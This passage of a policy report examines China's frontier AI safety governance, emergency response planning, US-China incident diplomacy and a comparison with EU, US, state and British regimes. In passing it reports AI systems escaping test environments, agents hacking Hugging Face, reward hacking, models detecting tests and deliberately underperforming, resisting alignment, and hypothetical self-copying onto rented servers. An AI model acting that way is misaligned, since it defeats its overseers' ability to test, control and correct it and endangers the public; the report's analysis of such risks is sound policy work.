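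One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), had already promised more by signing the international commitments that governments and companies negotiated for a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories agreed to publish a framework that defines intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep those risks below their thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frontier safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

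Few Chinese developers have shown the public how they test for such risks. A survey by Concordia AI found that three of 13 had published risk evaluations. Since then, Z.ai has shared more about how it assesses risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025), which compares leading developers. The index's reviewers thought that disclosures across the industry still fell short and that outside reviews were far from independent.

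News from 2026 suggests that companies are doing more. In September and October, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot AI had curbed the use of its Kimi models in cyberattacks. It also described how DeepSeek tries to stop agents from "reward hacking", or finding ways to score well without doing the task properly. But these are individual measures at four companies, and they don't show how many of the original 13 would now pass the same test.

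A company may test its models but publish nothing because it worries that a frank report would alarm regulators, help criminals or embarrass it in the press. Outsiders can't tell such a company from one that never tested its models. Publishing the test method and each model's risk zone would help them distinguish the two without giving away dangerous details.

CAICT is the body most likely to press for this. Concordia AI describes it as central to China's AI standards, safety evaluations and corporate commitments. CAICT's latest report publishes its security test results for coding models in full for the first time, and lists "alignment resistance", in which a model resists attempts to make it follow human wishes, as a frontier risk. CAICT could therefore compare companies' promises with its own test results, but it works under a ministry whose job is to promote the same companies.

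### Open-weight models

Voluntary safeguards are weakest for open-weight models, because users can remove them, yet Chinese companies keep releasing some of their best models with open weights. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard. The next day, Xi urged his audience in Shanghai to encourage open source, in a speech that also warned about loss of control. In August, British testers saw Kimi K3 leave its test environment.

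Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials were willing to accept the dangers of publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. The inference is reasonable, since Beijing has many ways to press a Chinese company to hold back a release, but it doesn't show that anyone in government tested the models for dangerous abilities first.

The government has strong reasons to allow these releases. Tech Policy Press points out that they have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win China goodwill while American companies keep their models closed. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that they help China's chip industry and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. Many of the models are also well suited to wide adoption because, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*,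 their developers prioritize efficient computing and flexible use by others.

Openness can also help with safety. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 to investigate, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. Defenders can inspect and alter an open model without waiting for its maker's permission. Attackers can do the same, so the effect on safety depends on which side gains more. In cybersecurity, defenders can use a model to find and repair their own weaknesses, but in biology attackers probably have the advantage, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than copying a model.

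Supporters of open release also argue that a new model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. This argument was good when Chinese models were well behind the frontier. It is weaker when an open model is among the best in the world, because the alternatives are then mostly closed services whose owners can watch for suspicious requests and block the user.

Commercial pressure may lead some companies to close their models before regulators require it. In The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, technicians from Moonshot say the company's research team favored open source, while its marketing team wanted the stronger revenue of closed models. ByteDance already publishes only some of its models. A company that closes its most capable model to make money also keeps control of the one with the greatest potential for misuse, so a commercial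 decision can also improve safety. But the company could reverse that decision as soon as a competitor's free model started to take its customers.

The Jamestown Foundation expects that Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" (分级管理) of open-weight models. Such a system could exempt small models and put conditions on the strongest, such as staged release. A developer might first offer a model only through its own servers, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights a few months later. The delay would give defenders time to prepare, but not for abilities that nobody discovered during those months.

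So far, the government has been more active in protecting China's technology from foreigners. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public. Concordia AI concluded that this was "not the end of open weight". The draft would not address dangerous models inside China.

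### Does guidance harden into rules?

The importance of this voluntary material depends largely on whether it later becomes binding regulation. Sheehan and Singer think much of it could. They compare the Framework with a voluntary risk guide published by an American standards agency in 2023, and expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by that autumn. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. That edition's warning about emotional dependence became a binding rule on companion chatbots within a year.

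Industry can also start the process. In 央广网's report on Framework 3.0, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said that trade bodies could bring users and security firms together to write group standards, some of which might become industry or national standards. A recommended standard can become nearly compulsory if the CAC uses it to decide which services may launch, as it did with chatbots.

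However, this move from voluntary guidance to binding rules may not extend to frontier risks. Concordia AI found that China's first national standards on AI security, issued in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. The idea of registering systems above a computing threshold predates the warning about emotional dependence but has not been adopted. Officials may also prefer voluntary measures in the long run. According to Sheehan and Singer, China's AI policy community hopes that technical standards and model tests will provide enough protection without burdensome new regulation.

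The rules on labeling AI content and companion chatbots are a poor guide to how frontier safety rules will develop. They dealt with harms that parents and journalists could see, inspectors can check many of the duties by opening an app, and the leading developers lost little by complying. Tests of whether a model would help someone misuse pathogens lack these advantages, because the harm hasn't happened yet, few officials could judge the results, and a failed test might hold back one of the country's best models.

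Agents are more likely than frontier models to come under binding rules soon, because officials have said they want filing and recalls for agents in sectors such as healthcare. If the standard on risk grades lets capability alone put a frontier model in the top grade, regulators will have a technical definition they can copy into a rule or the general AI law. If it also requires a sensitive setting or a large number of users, a developer could train and test an extremely capable model internally without reaching the top grade.

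## Emergency plans and international cooperation

For AI catastrophes that no single company can contain, Chinese official texts propose relying on the emergency system China already uses for earthquakes and epidemics, and on cooperation with other governments. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability during testing can stop the project by itself, but it can do much less once the model has copied itself onto other companies' computers or someone has released a virus designed with its help.

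### How China grades and escalates a disaster

China has built its emergency system since the early 2000s around a formula called "One Plan, Three Systems". The plan is the set of emergency plans that each level of government keeps, and the three systems are the institutions, procedures and laws behind them. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding and rescuing people, and helping the area recover and rebuild.

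The law sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies into four grades by how much harm they do and how far it spreads. Each kind has its own thresholds. A workplace accident, for example, reaches the top grade if it kills at least 30 people, seriously injures at least 100 or causes direct losses of at least 100 million yuan (about $14 million). The county government responds first and reports to the level above. If it can't control the harm, a higher level takes over, and the State Council can lead the response to the worst disasters.

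During a response, officials can ban the use of equipment, close premises and stop business activities that might spread the harm. In principle, they could use these powers to shut down a data center where a runaway model was operating.

AI became part of China's emergency planning system in February 2025, when the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. Zhang and colleagues report that the plan lists AI security incidents among the areas for "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. They define AI catastrophes as events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and conclude that the authorities are seriously considering such events. The list is weaker evidence than they suggest, because it also includes data security, and officials might monitor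 AI mainly for fraud or rumors. But local governments have to act on a national plan, so their emergency planners now have a reason to ask who would deal with an AI incident.

The grades could mislead those planners because they mostly measure harm that has already happened. That works well for a mine collapse, but a model that has just copied itself onto a thousand machines may not have hurt anyone, so the incident would fall below even the lowest threshold for an accident. Starting at the county level is also a poor fit for software that can cross provincial borders in seconds. The law lets a county skip levels when it reports an emergency, but someone there would first have to recognize what was happening.

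### TC260's guide to AI incidents

In September 2025, TC260 published a practice guide for generative AI providers on handling security incidents. Practice guides rank below even recommended standards, so companies face no penalty for ignoring this one. A separate CAC rule, in force since November 2025, does require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, and most operators must do so within four hours.

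*AI Safety in China* groups the guide's incidents into three types. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories, which TC260 took from an existing national standard on cybersecurity incidents.

| Type of incident | Examples |
|---|---|
| Content security | Illegal or harmful output, including instructions for hacking or stealing data |
| Data security | Leaked or altered data, or "poisoned" data that corrupts a model |
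| Cyberattack | Tampering with a model, or flooding a service with requests until it fails |

A company grades an incident from Level 1, the most serious, to Level 4, based on the importance of the services or data affected, the business losses and the harm to society. Examples include large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security (Level 1) and a mass leak of sensitive personal data (Level 2).

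The guide's steps follow the four phases of the national system. In advance, a company sets up a response team, decides when staff must alert their superiors, and holds training and drills. While the service is running, it monitors users' inputs, the model's answers and parameters, and network traffic, with automatic alerts. When something goes wrong, staff classify the incident, contain it by suspending the service or retraining the model, and notify regulators. Afterwards, they investigate and update their plans.

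If a coding agent at a Hangzhou company copied itself to rented servers in three provinces, the company's monitoring might detect the unusual traffic, and the response team could then suspend the public service. But suspending the service wouldn't affect the copies, and retraining would change only the original. The team might also grade the incident as a minor fault if no important service had failed and nobody had lost money.

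TC260 evidently wrote the guide with other incidents in mind. AI Safety in China notes that the guide briefly mentions cyberattacks that use AI, but not loss of control or other dangerous misuse, such as help with weapons. The newsletter still expects the guide to build skills and reporting channels that could later be used for frontier risks. This is plausible, since a team that has practiced responding to data leaks would already know whom to contact if it lost control of a model.

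### Planning for dangerous abilities in advance

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues published *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, which proposes adding frontier safety policies to the emergency system. In a later version, they explain how regulators could require these policies through the filing procedure for public chatbots. They argue that the policies fit the first two phases of the Emergency Response Law, preparation and monitoring. Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what it would do about each, then regularly tests its models for those abilities.

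They compare these tests to the work of the China Earthquake Administration, which watches for tremors to warn people. Such tests address the main weakness of the existing grades, because a result can trigger action before anyone is hurt. For instance, a company's policy might be to offer a model only to approved laboratories if the model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Its managers would then have settled the question before a launch date and a competitor's new product made it harder to discuss calmly.

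However, an AI model, unlike an earthquake, might hide signs of danger. TC260's own Framework 3.0 reports that some models recognize tests and deliberately perform worse. If a monitoring system detects no danger, there may be none, or the model may have concealed it.

For response and recovery, Zhang and colleagues suggest measures that go beyond a developer's own policy. Companies that rent out computing power could watch for signs that a model was copying itself and cut off the hardware it needed. Developers could call on outside experts they had vetted in advance. After an incident, investigators would look for causes without assigning blame, so that staff would speak honestly. Companies and officials would then rehearse similar emergencies. In the Hangzhou example, the owners of the rented servers are best placed to stop the copies, but TC260 wrote its guide for AI service providers.

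Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies work only for dangers someone can foresee and test for. The policies also depend on companies keeping their word, and companies' record on this is poor. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, but Zhang and colleagues report that none has published the safety framework it promised. In February 2026, Anthropic, which wrote the first policy of this kind in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a reason to write such policies into binding rules.

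China also lacks a clear legal power to halt a dangerous AI project before an emergency. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve". According to Concordia AI, it would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies, under strict criteria to prevent abuse. Existing emergency powers are designed for disasters that have begun or are imminent, whereas Zhou's proposal would cover a model still in the laboratory. He wants China to pass a comprehensive AI law first, but acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs one.

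### From a global initiative to a new organization

China's main international proposals have combined safety with a complaint about American restrictions since the first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls for tests based on levels of risk, for AI that always stays under human control, and for cooperation to keep AI away from terrorists. It also claims an equal right for every country to develop AI and opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that Chinese diplomats use for American sanctions and export controls.

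The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has 13 points, one of which is about safety. It asks countries to share information on AI threats and develop emergency responses. Most of the others concern development, including innovation, infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report from a Fudan University research center, describes the following year as a move from principles to institutions, training and projects.

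The largest of these projects is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China also proposed in July 2025. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by the launch in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Xi presented it as a response to the call of the Global South (developing countries). According to AI Safety in China, he had earlier told Asia-Pacific leaders that the organization would promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Chinese vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said it could complement the United Nations' work.

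The phrase "governance rules" is broad enough to include safety, so members could use WAICO to agree on tests or warnings. But Xinhua's account of the launch mentions no power to inspect laboratories, test models or order a developer to stop. The foreign leaders who praised WAICO at the ceremony came from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand, none of which has a leading frontier developer.

The conference's official statement also put development first. The first five points of the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Beijing Review, 2026) cover innovation, the spread of AI through industry and households, open source, data, and sustainable AI. The statement calls for balancing development and security, and for countries to encourage open-source projects "in a responsible manner". That passage doesn't explain what a responsible developer should do before publishing a powerful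 model.

### A proposal to halt dangerous work across borders

The most ambitious Chinese-hosted safety proposal came from the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes. Its late 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, warns of threats to strategic security, international peace and human survival. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and about 40 experts contributed.

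They propose four main measures against major risks:

- agreement on preventing AI from escaping human control, with requirements for its use in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile work;
- international monitoring and joint testing of frontier models;
- shared rules for critical resources such as computing power, data and open-source algorithms;
- an emergency mechanism that could quickly suspend hazardous research, restrict money and technology, or halt a dangerous deployment.

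The experts draw on treaties for other dangers, such as the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges governments to warn others when radiation may cross their borders. Governments adopted it in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had admitted only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. An AI model that escaped from a laboratory would produce no fallout, so foreign governments might have no way to find out until it broke into their own networks. They would therefore depend more heavily on the honesty of the government of the country where it escaped.

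Under the proposal, experts would discuss routine risks, while national leaders could take up risks that threatened whole systems. A UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly would coordinate the work and could gradually establish legal duties through conventions. The experts who made the proposal want broad membership because a gap in one country's rules could endanger everyone. They point out that 118 of the UN's 193 member states had joined none of seven major AI governance initiatives.

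Enforcement is the weak point. The experts suggest regular reviews that would link a country's compliance to its international reputation, but a government that believed a model would give it a military advantage might accept the damage to its reputation. They also don't specify which test result would justify stopping a project, so two governments could accept the emergency mechanism in principle but disagree about when to use it.

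The CAC's connection to the conference makes Chinese regulators more likely to read the proposal. Concordia AI thinks the proposal could shape their views, but notes that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't address AI safety. It concludes that experts, rather than political leaders, were still driving the discussion of frontier risks there.

### An incident channel with the United States

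China and the United States had held one round of official AI talks, in May 2024, and AI returned to their leaders' agenda in 2026. On 20 September, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out chip export controls. This probably made agreement easier, since neither side had to concede anything in their main technology dispute.

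Xi and Trump accepted the idea at their Washington summit later that week. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports an agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. Beijing later called the AI dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

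The two governments described the agreement in different words. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said they had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or "SI", Trump's preferred name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The American text announces a channel for "SI incidents", while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents".

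The difference could matter because Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. TC260's guide gives misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most serious kind of AI incident. American officials would be unlikely to warn Beijing about political speech, and might expect to hear only about an escaped model or a major cyberattack. Unless the two sides agree on a list of incidents to report, each could fail to report something that the other considers an emergency.

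Bessent gave more details on 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing AI. Another account of his speech, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), says he expected both sides to discuss how they test advanced models before release and keep human judgment in command. It adds that Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

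On 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen began, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Beijing's refusal to slow down

Two weeks before the Washington summit, China rejected a more demanding idea, a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the slowdown in an essay published on 12 September and said it would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, and wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

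On 14 September, the Chinese foreign ministry responded to the Anthropic CEO's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The state-run Global Times also dismissed the essay. The American government didn't support the CEO's proposal either. Trump had played down calls for a slowdown the day before and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

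Beijing had good reason to refuse, because if both countries slowed down while the chip restrictions remained, China would be agreeing to stay behind. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, who calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing won't put at risk after years of catching up. In the same article, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI sees more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume, because TC260 published Framework 3.0, with its warnings about self-improving AI, in the same week as the ministry's reply.

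Chinese officials may share some of Amodei's fears and still believe that a slowdown on his terms would leave them weaker. A better test of their views would be an offer that applied equally to both countries and relaxed the chip restrictions in exchange for inspections. If Beijing refused that too, fear of falling behind would be a weaker explanation, although Beijing might still object to foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

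A month later, on 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed its own draft export controls, which cover technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters, among others. AsiaOne reported that the ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. A Chinese company could need a license to install a restricted model in a foreign data center, but would not need one to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. ChinaTalk reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

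This distinction suggests that the draft aims more to protect know-how than to prevent misuse, because a foreign criminal can get the same dangerous advice through an app as from a model in a local data center. The distinction still has some safety value, since the Chinese provider of an app can watch for suspicious requests and block the user. But the draft's exemption for open-source releases removes that advantage for models that anyone can download. The licensing system would be more useful for preventing catastrophes if officials also considered the results of tests for dangerous abilities when deciding on license applications.

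### Lower risk or more influence?

The incident channel offers the strongest case that China's diplomacy lowers catastrophic risk. If AI agents like those that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 broke into a Chinese bank's systems, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American government operation and retaliate. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent that and help the bank's engineers stop the agents. According to AI Safety in China, Li Yan of a leading Chinese national security think tank has warned of both loss of control over AI and misjudgment between great powers.

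Several analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI dialogue would matter more in the long run than the extended tariff truce. Their optimism depends on officials being willing to report their own side's failures. A government might hesitate to admit that one of its leading companies had lost control of a model, especially if the warning revealed how capable the model was. The channel would be more reliable if the two sides first used it to report minor incidents, which are easier to admit.

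WAICO could also reduce risk, although less directly. Copies of a runaway model might spread to poorly protected servers in any country, and a government with trained staff would have a better chance of finding them. Helping developing countries could therefore strengthen the weakest points in the world's defenses. Teaching people to use AI wouldn't achieve this by itself, and wider access also lets more people misuse it. The effect would depend on how much of the training dealt with security.

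WAICO fits the influence explanation better. China gains customers and political support when other countries build on its technology. Yao cites Malaysia, where a local company runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, and a national laboratory has adapted Z.ai's models for the country's own platform. A government in that position has reason to prefer Chinese technical standards and oppose American chip controls. Yao describes such projects as international public goods that help countries avoid dependence, but a country that switches from American to Chinese suppliers may just become dependent on China instead.

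A country can gain influence and improve safety at the same time. The United States gained influence from its leading role in nuclear safeguards, and the inspections were still useful. China could use WAICO to persuade its members to test imported models, including Chinese ones, for dangerous abilities. That would be good evidence of a safety purpose, because the tests could reduce Chinese companies' sales.

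Even then, WAICO and the UN could do little about the most powerful models unless the United States and China accepted limits on their developers. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' attempts to assert centralized control over AI. China can therefore support a strong UN role with little risk that it will soon have to obey UN rules. The incident channel requires less of both countries, but it includes the two governments whose companies are most likely to cause an emergency.

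A warning is useful only if the government that receives it can act on it. Su thinks China's centralized authority over infrastructure and business may help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States could. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions in the same article that neither government appears ready for a real loss of control. If the US government warned that an American model was copying itself onto Chinese servers, Chinese officials would need to know which data centers to contact, whether those centers could identify the copies, and who had the authority to order them to cut the power.

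## China compared with the European Union, the United States and Britain

China requires companies to get official approval before they launch a public chatbot, but it relies mostly on voluntary measures to address the dangers of frontier models. The European Union (EU) lets companies launch chatbots without a permit, but it imposes legal duties on the developer of the underlying model if the model could cause harm on a very large scale. The US federal government ruled out a licensing system in writing but later held back models from two companies. California and New York rely on disclosure, and Britain relies on agreements with developers.

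### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Commission's *AI Act* describes the EU's AI law as the first legal framework on AI. The law has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities could harm public health, safety or society across the EU. It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add models it considers equally capable. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will.

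Article 55 gives these developers four duties:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and hacking.

A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Developers can sign it or show another way that they comply. Signatories must examine the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance how much risk would be unacceptable and send a safety report to the Commission's AI Office before releasing a model. Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines work similarly, but Chinese developers can ignore them without penalty.

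The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. According to Yicai, the AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model, order corrections and have the model withdrawn from the market. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The office's first step, on 24 August, was to send developers formal requests for information, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

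The office may struggle to do much more. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) reports that by October the Commission faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement. Other parts of the law are late. Yicai notes that the EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and that only eight member states had told the Commission their contact points for market supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

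### Voluntary access and sudden orders in Washington

The United States has no general federal AI law. President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, but it deals mainly with hacking. It directs security agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, America's electronic spy agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. This part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. The order also creates no rights that a company or citizen could enforce in court.

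Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that on 26 June, at officials' request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and that the administration approved a broad launch in early July.

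The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls this licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, makes the same argument. Any developer that saw what happened to Anthropic has a reason to ask for permission first, though two interventions in one month don't prove that every future model will need it. Just Security, a law and policy forum, adds that both the White House and the companies can gain power from a voluntary scheme.

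The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August but kept it private. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework isn't classified, but the threshold for which models it covers is, according to The Next Web. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and a month later (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). People who had seen it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models and so excludes every open-weight model.

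Government scientists also test models under separate agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to evaluations before deployment. Congress might replace this patchwork. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models.

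### State laws and Britain's voluntary approach

Trump warned US states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly doing so, according to the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, lists California, New York and Illinois as the three states with frontier AI laws. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

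California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies may not punish employees who report a serious danger.

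Unlike TC260, California's legislature defined catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes by an unsupervised model, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Numerical thresholds make it harder for a company to argue that a danger was too small to qualify.

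New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. An earlier version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed the ban. A second bill would go further by requiring independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and it could limit companies' computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

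AEI defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Chinese officials give much the same reason for agile governance but draw a different conclusion. California requires developers to publish their safety plans and leaves much of the checking to outsiders, whereas TC260 offers developers advice and lets them keep their plans private.

Britain has no law on frontier models. Existing regulators apply older laws in their own fields, and the AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models that developers agree to share. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister's office published Andy Burnham's call for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His wording is close to Xi's. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

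Comparing the regimes by binding force, timing, scope and official discretion shows why "heavy-handed" and "light-touch" don't describe any of them well.

| Feature | China | European Union | US federal government | California and New York | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Binding for public services, advisory for frontier dangers | Binding law | Voluntary order, but binding export controls | Binding laws | Voluntary |
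| When the state can act | Before launch | Before or after release | Before release, if the developer agrees or officials use export controls | After a breach | Before release, if the developer agrees |
| Scope | Services that can influence public opinion | Most capable general-purpose models | Closed models with strong cyber abilities | Models above 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties for large companies | Models that developers share or publish |
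| Officials' discretion | Wide, with no deadline for approving a chatbot | Limited by grounds set in law | Very wide, with a classified threshold | Narrow | Little formal power to use |
| Public disclosure | List of approved services, not their test results | Summary of training data, and of safety reports where necessary | Unpublished framework | Safety frameworks and release reports | Some test results |
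| Independent checks | Officials try out chatbots; outside tests are optional | AI Office can test models or appoint experts | Government testers, by agreement | No audit required in either state yet | Government institute, by agreement |
| Challenge in court | Companies can sue over a decision but not over a ministry rule | EU courts review orders and fines | Federal courts, though the order itself creates no rights | California must go to court to collect a penalty | Courts can review official decisions, but there are few to review |

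The American order is the least demanding text in the table, yet officials acting outside it took two leading models away from the public. They used export controls, which Congress created to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, so nobody could have predicted this by reading the order.

### A dangerous open-weight model under each regime

Suppose a developer with annual revenue above $500 million plans to publish the weights of a new model next week. Training the model took more than 10²⁶ calculations. In a late test, biology students using the model completed most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus, while students with only a search engine failed early on.

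**European Union.** The developer should already have told the Commission about the model, because open models lose their exemptions when they carry systemic risk. If the developer has signed the code of practice, it must describe the danger in its safety report and reduce it to an acceptable level before release. The duty to report serious incidents probably doesn't apply yet, since the test hurt nobody. The Commission can examine the model and restrict its release. A developer that hid the result would risk a fine of up to €60 million if it had €2 billion in sales. If the weights were already public, the Commission could have the official download page taken down but could not recall the copies.

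**US federal government.** No federal rule on frontier models requires the developer to report the test. The June order covers hacking rather than biology, and the unpublished framework leaves out open models. According to Axios, the framework also expressly rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Officials might try export controls, as they did with Anthropic, but they would have to act within the week, because American export rules generally exempt published information.

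**California and New York.** Under California's law, the developer must follow its published safety framework and summarize its assessment of catastrophic risk when it releases the model, though it can leave out details that would endanger the public. The result isn't a "critical safety incident", a term that covers events such as actual harm or a model deceiving its developer. GCSP suggests an international definition that would include failed biological safeguards, which might cover this case if the model had been built to refuse such requests. No California official can stop the release. The attorney general could sue if the developer concealed the danger, but a $1 million fine is small for such a company. New York's law is similar, with higher fines for repeat offenders, but doesn't take effect until January.

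In Britain, the developer has no duty to tell anyone, and no official has a specific power to stop the release. The AI Security Institute, like any laboratory, could download the weights after release and test them without permission. Those tests would warn the public but wouldn't stop criminals from getting the model.

**China.** The developer has no clear duty to report the result. Chinese filing rules apply to public chatbots, not published weights. TC260's guidance is voluntary and the CAC's binding rule covers cybersecurity incidents, although GCSP writes that China's frameworks "require" rapid reporting of serious incidents. Officials could still stop the release, probably with just an informal request, because a Chinese developer needs their goodwill for its apps, data centers and government contracts. A developer that stayed silent would probably break no rule specific to AI, though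 prosecutors could turn to general criminal law after an attack.

Only the EU gives a regulator both the legal right to learn about such a model and the legal power to stop its release. China may in practice have more power to stop the release, but someone would have to tell officials about the test within a week.

### What 44 policy documents have in common

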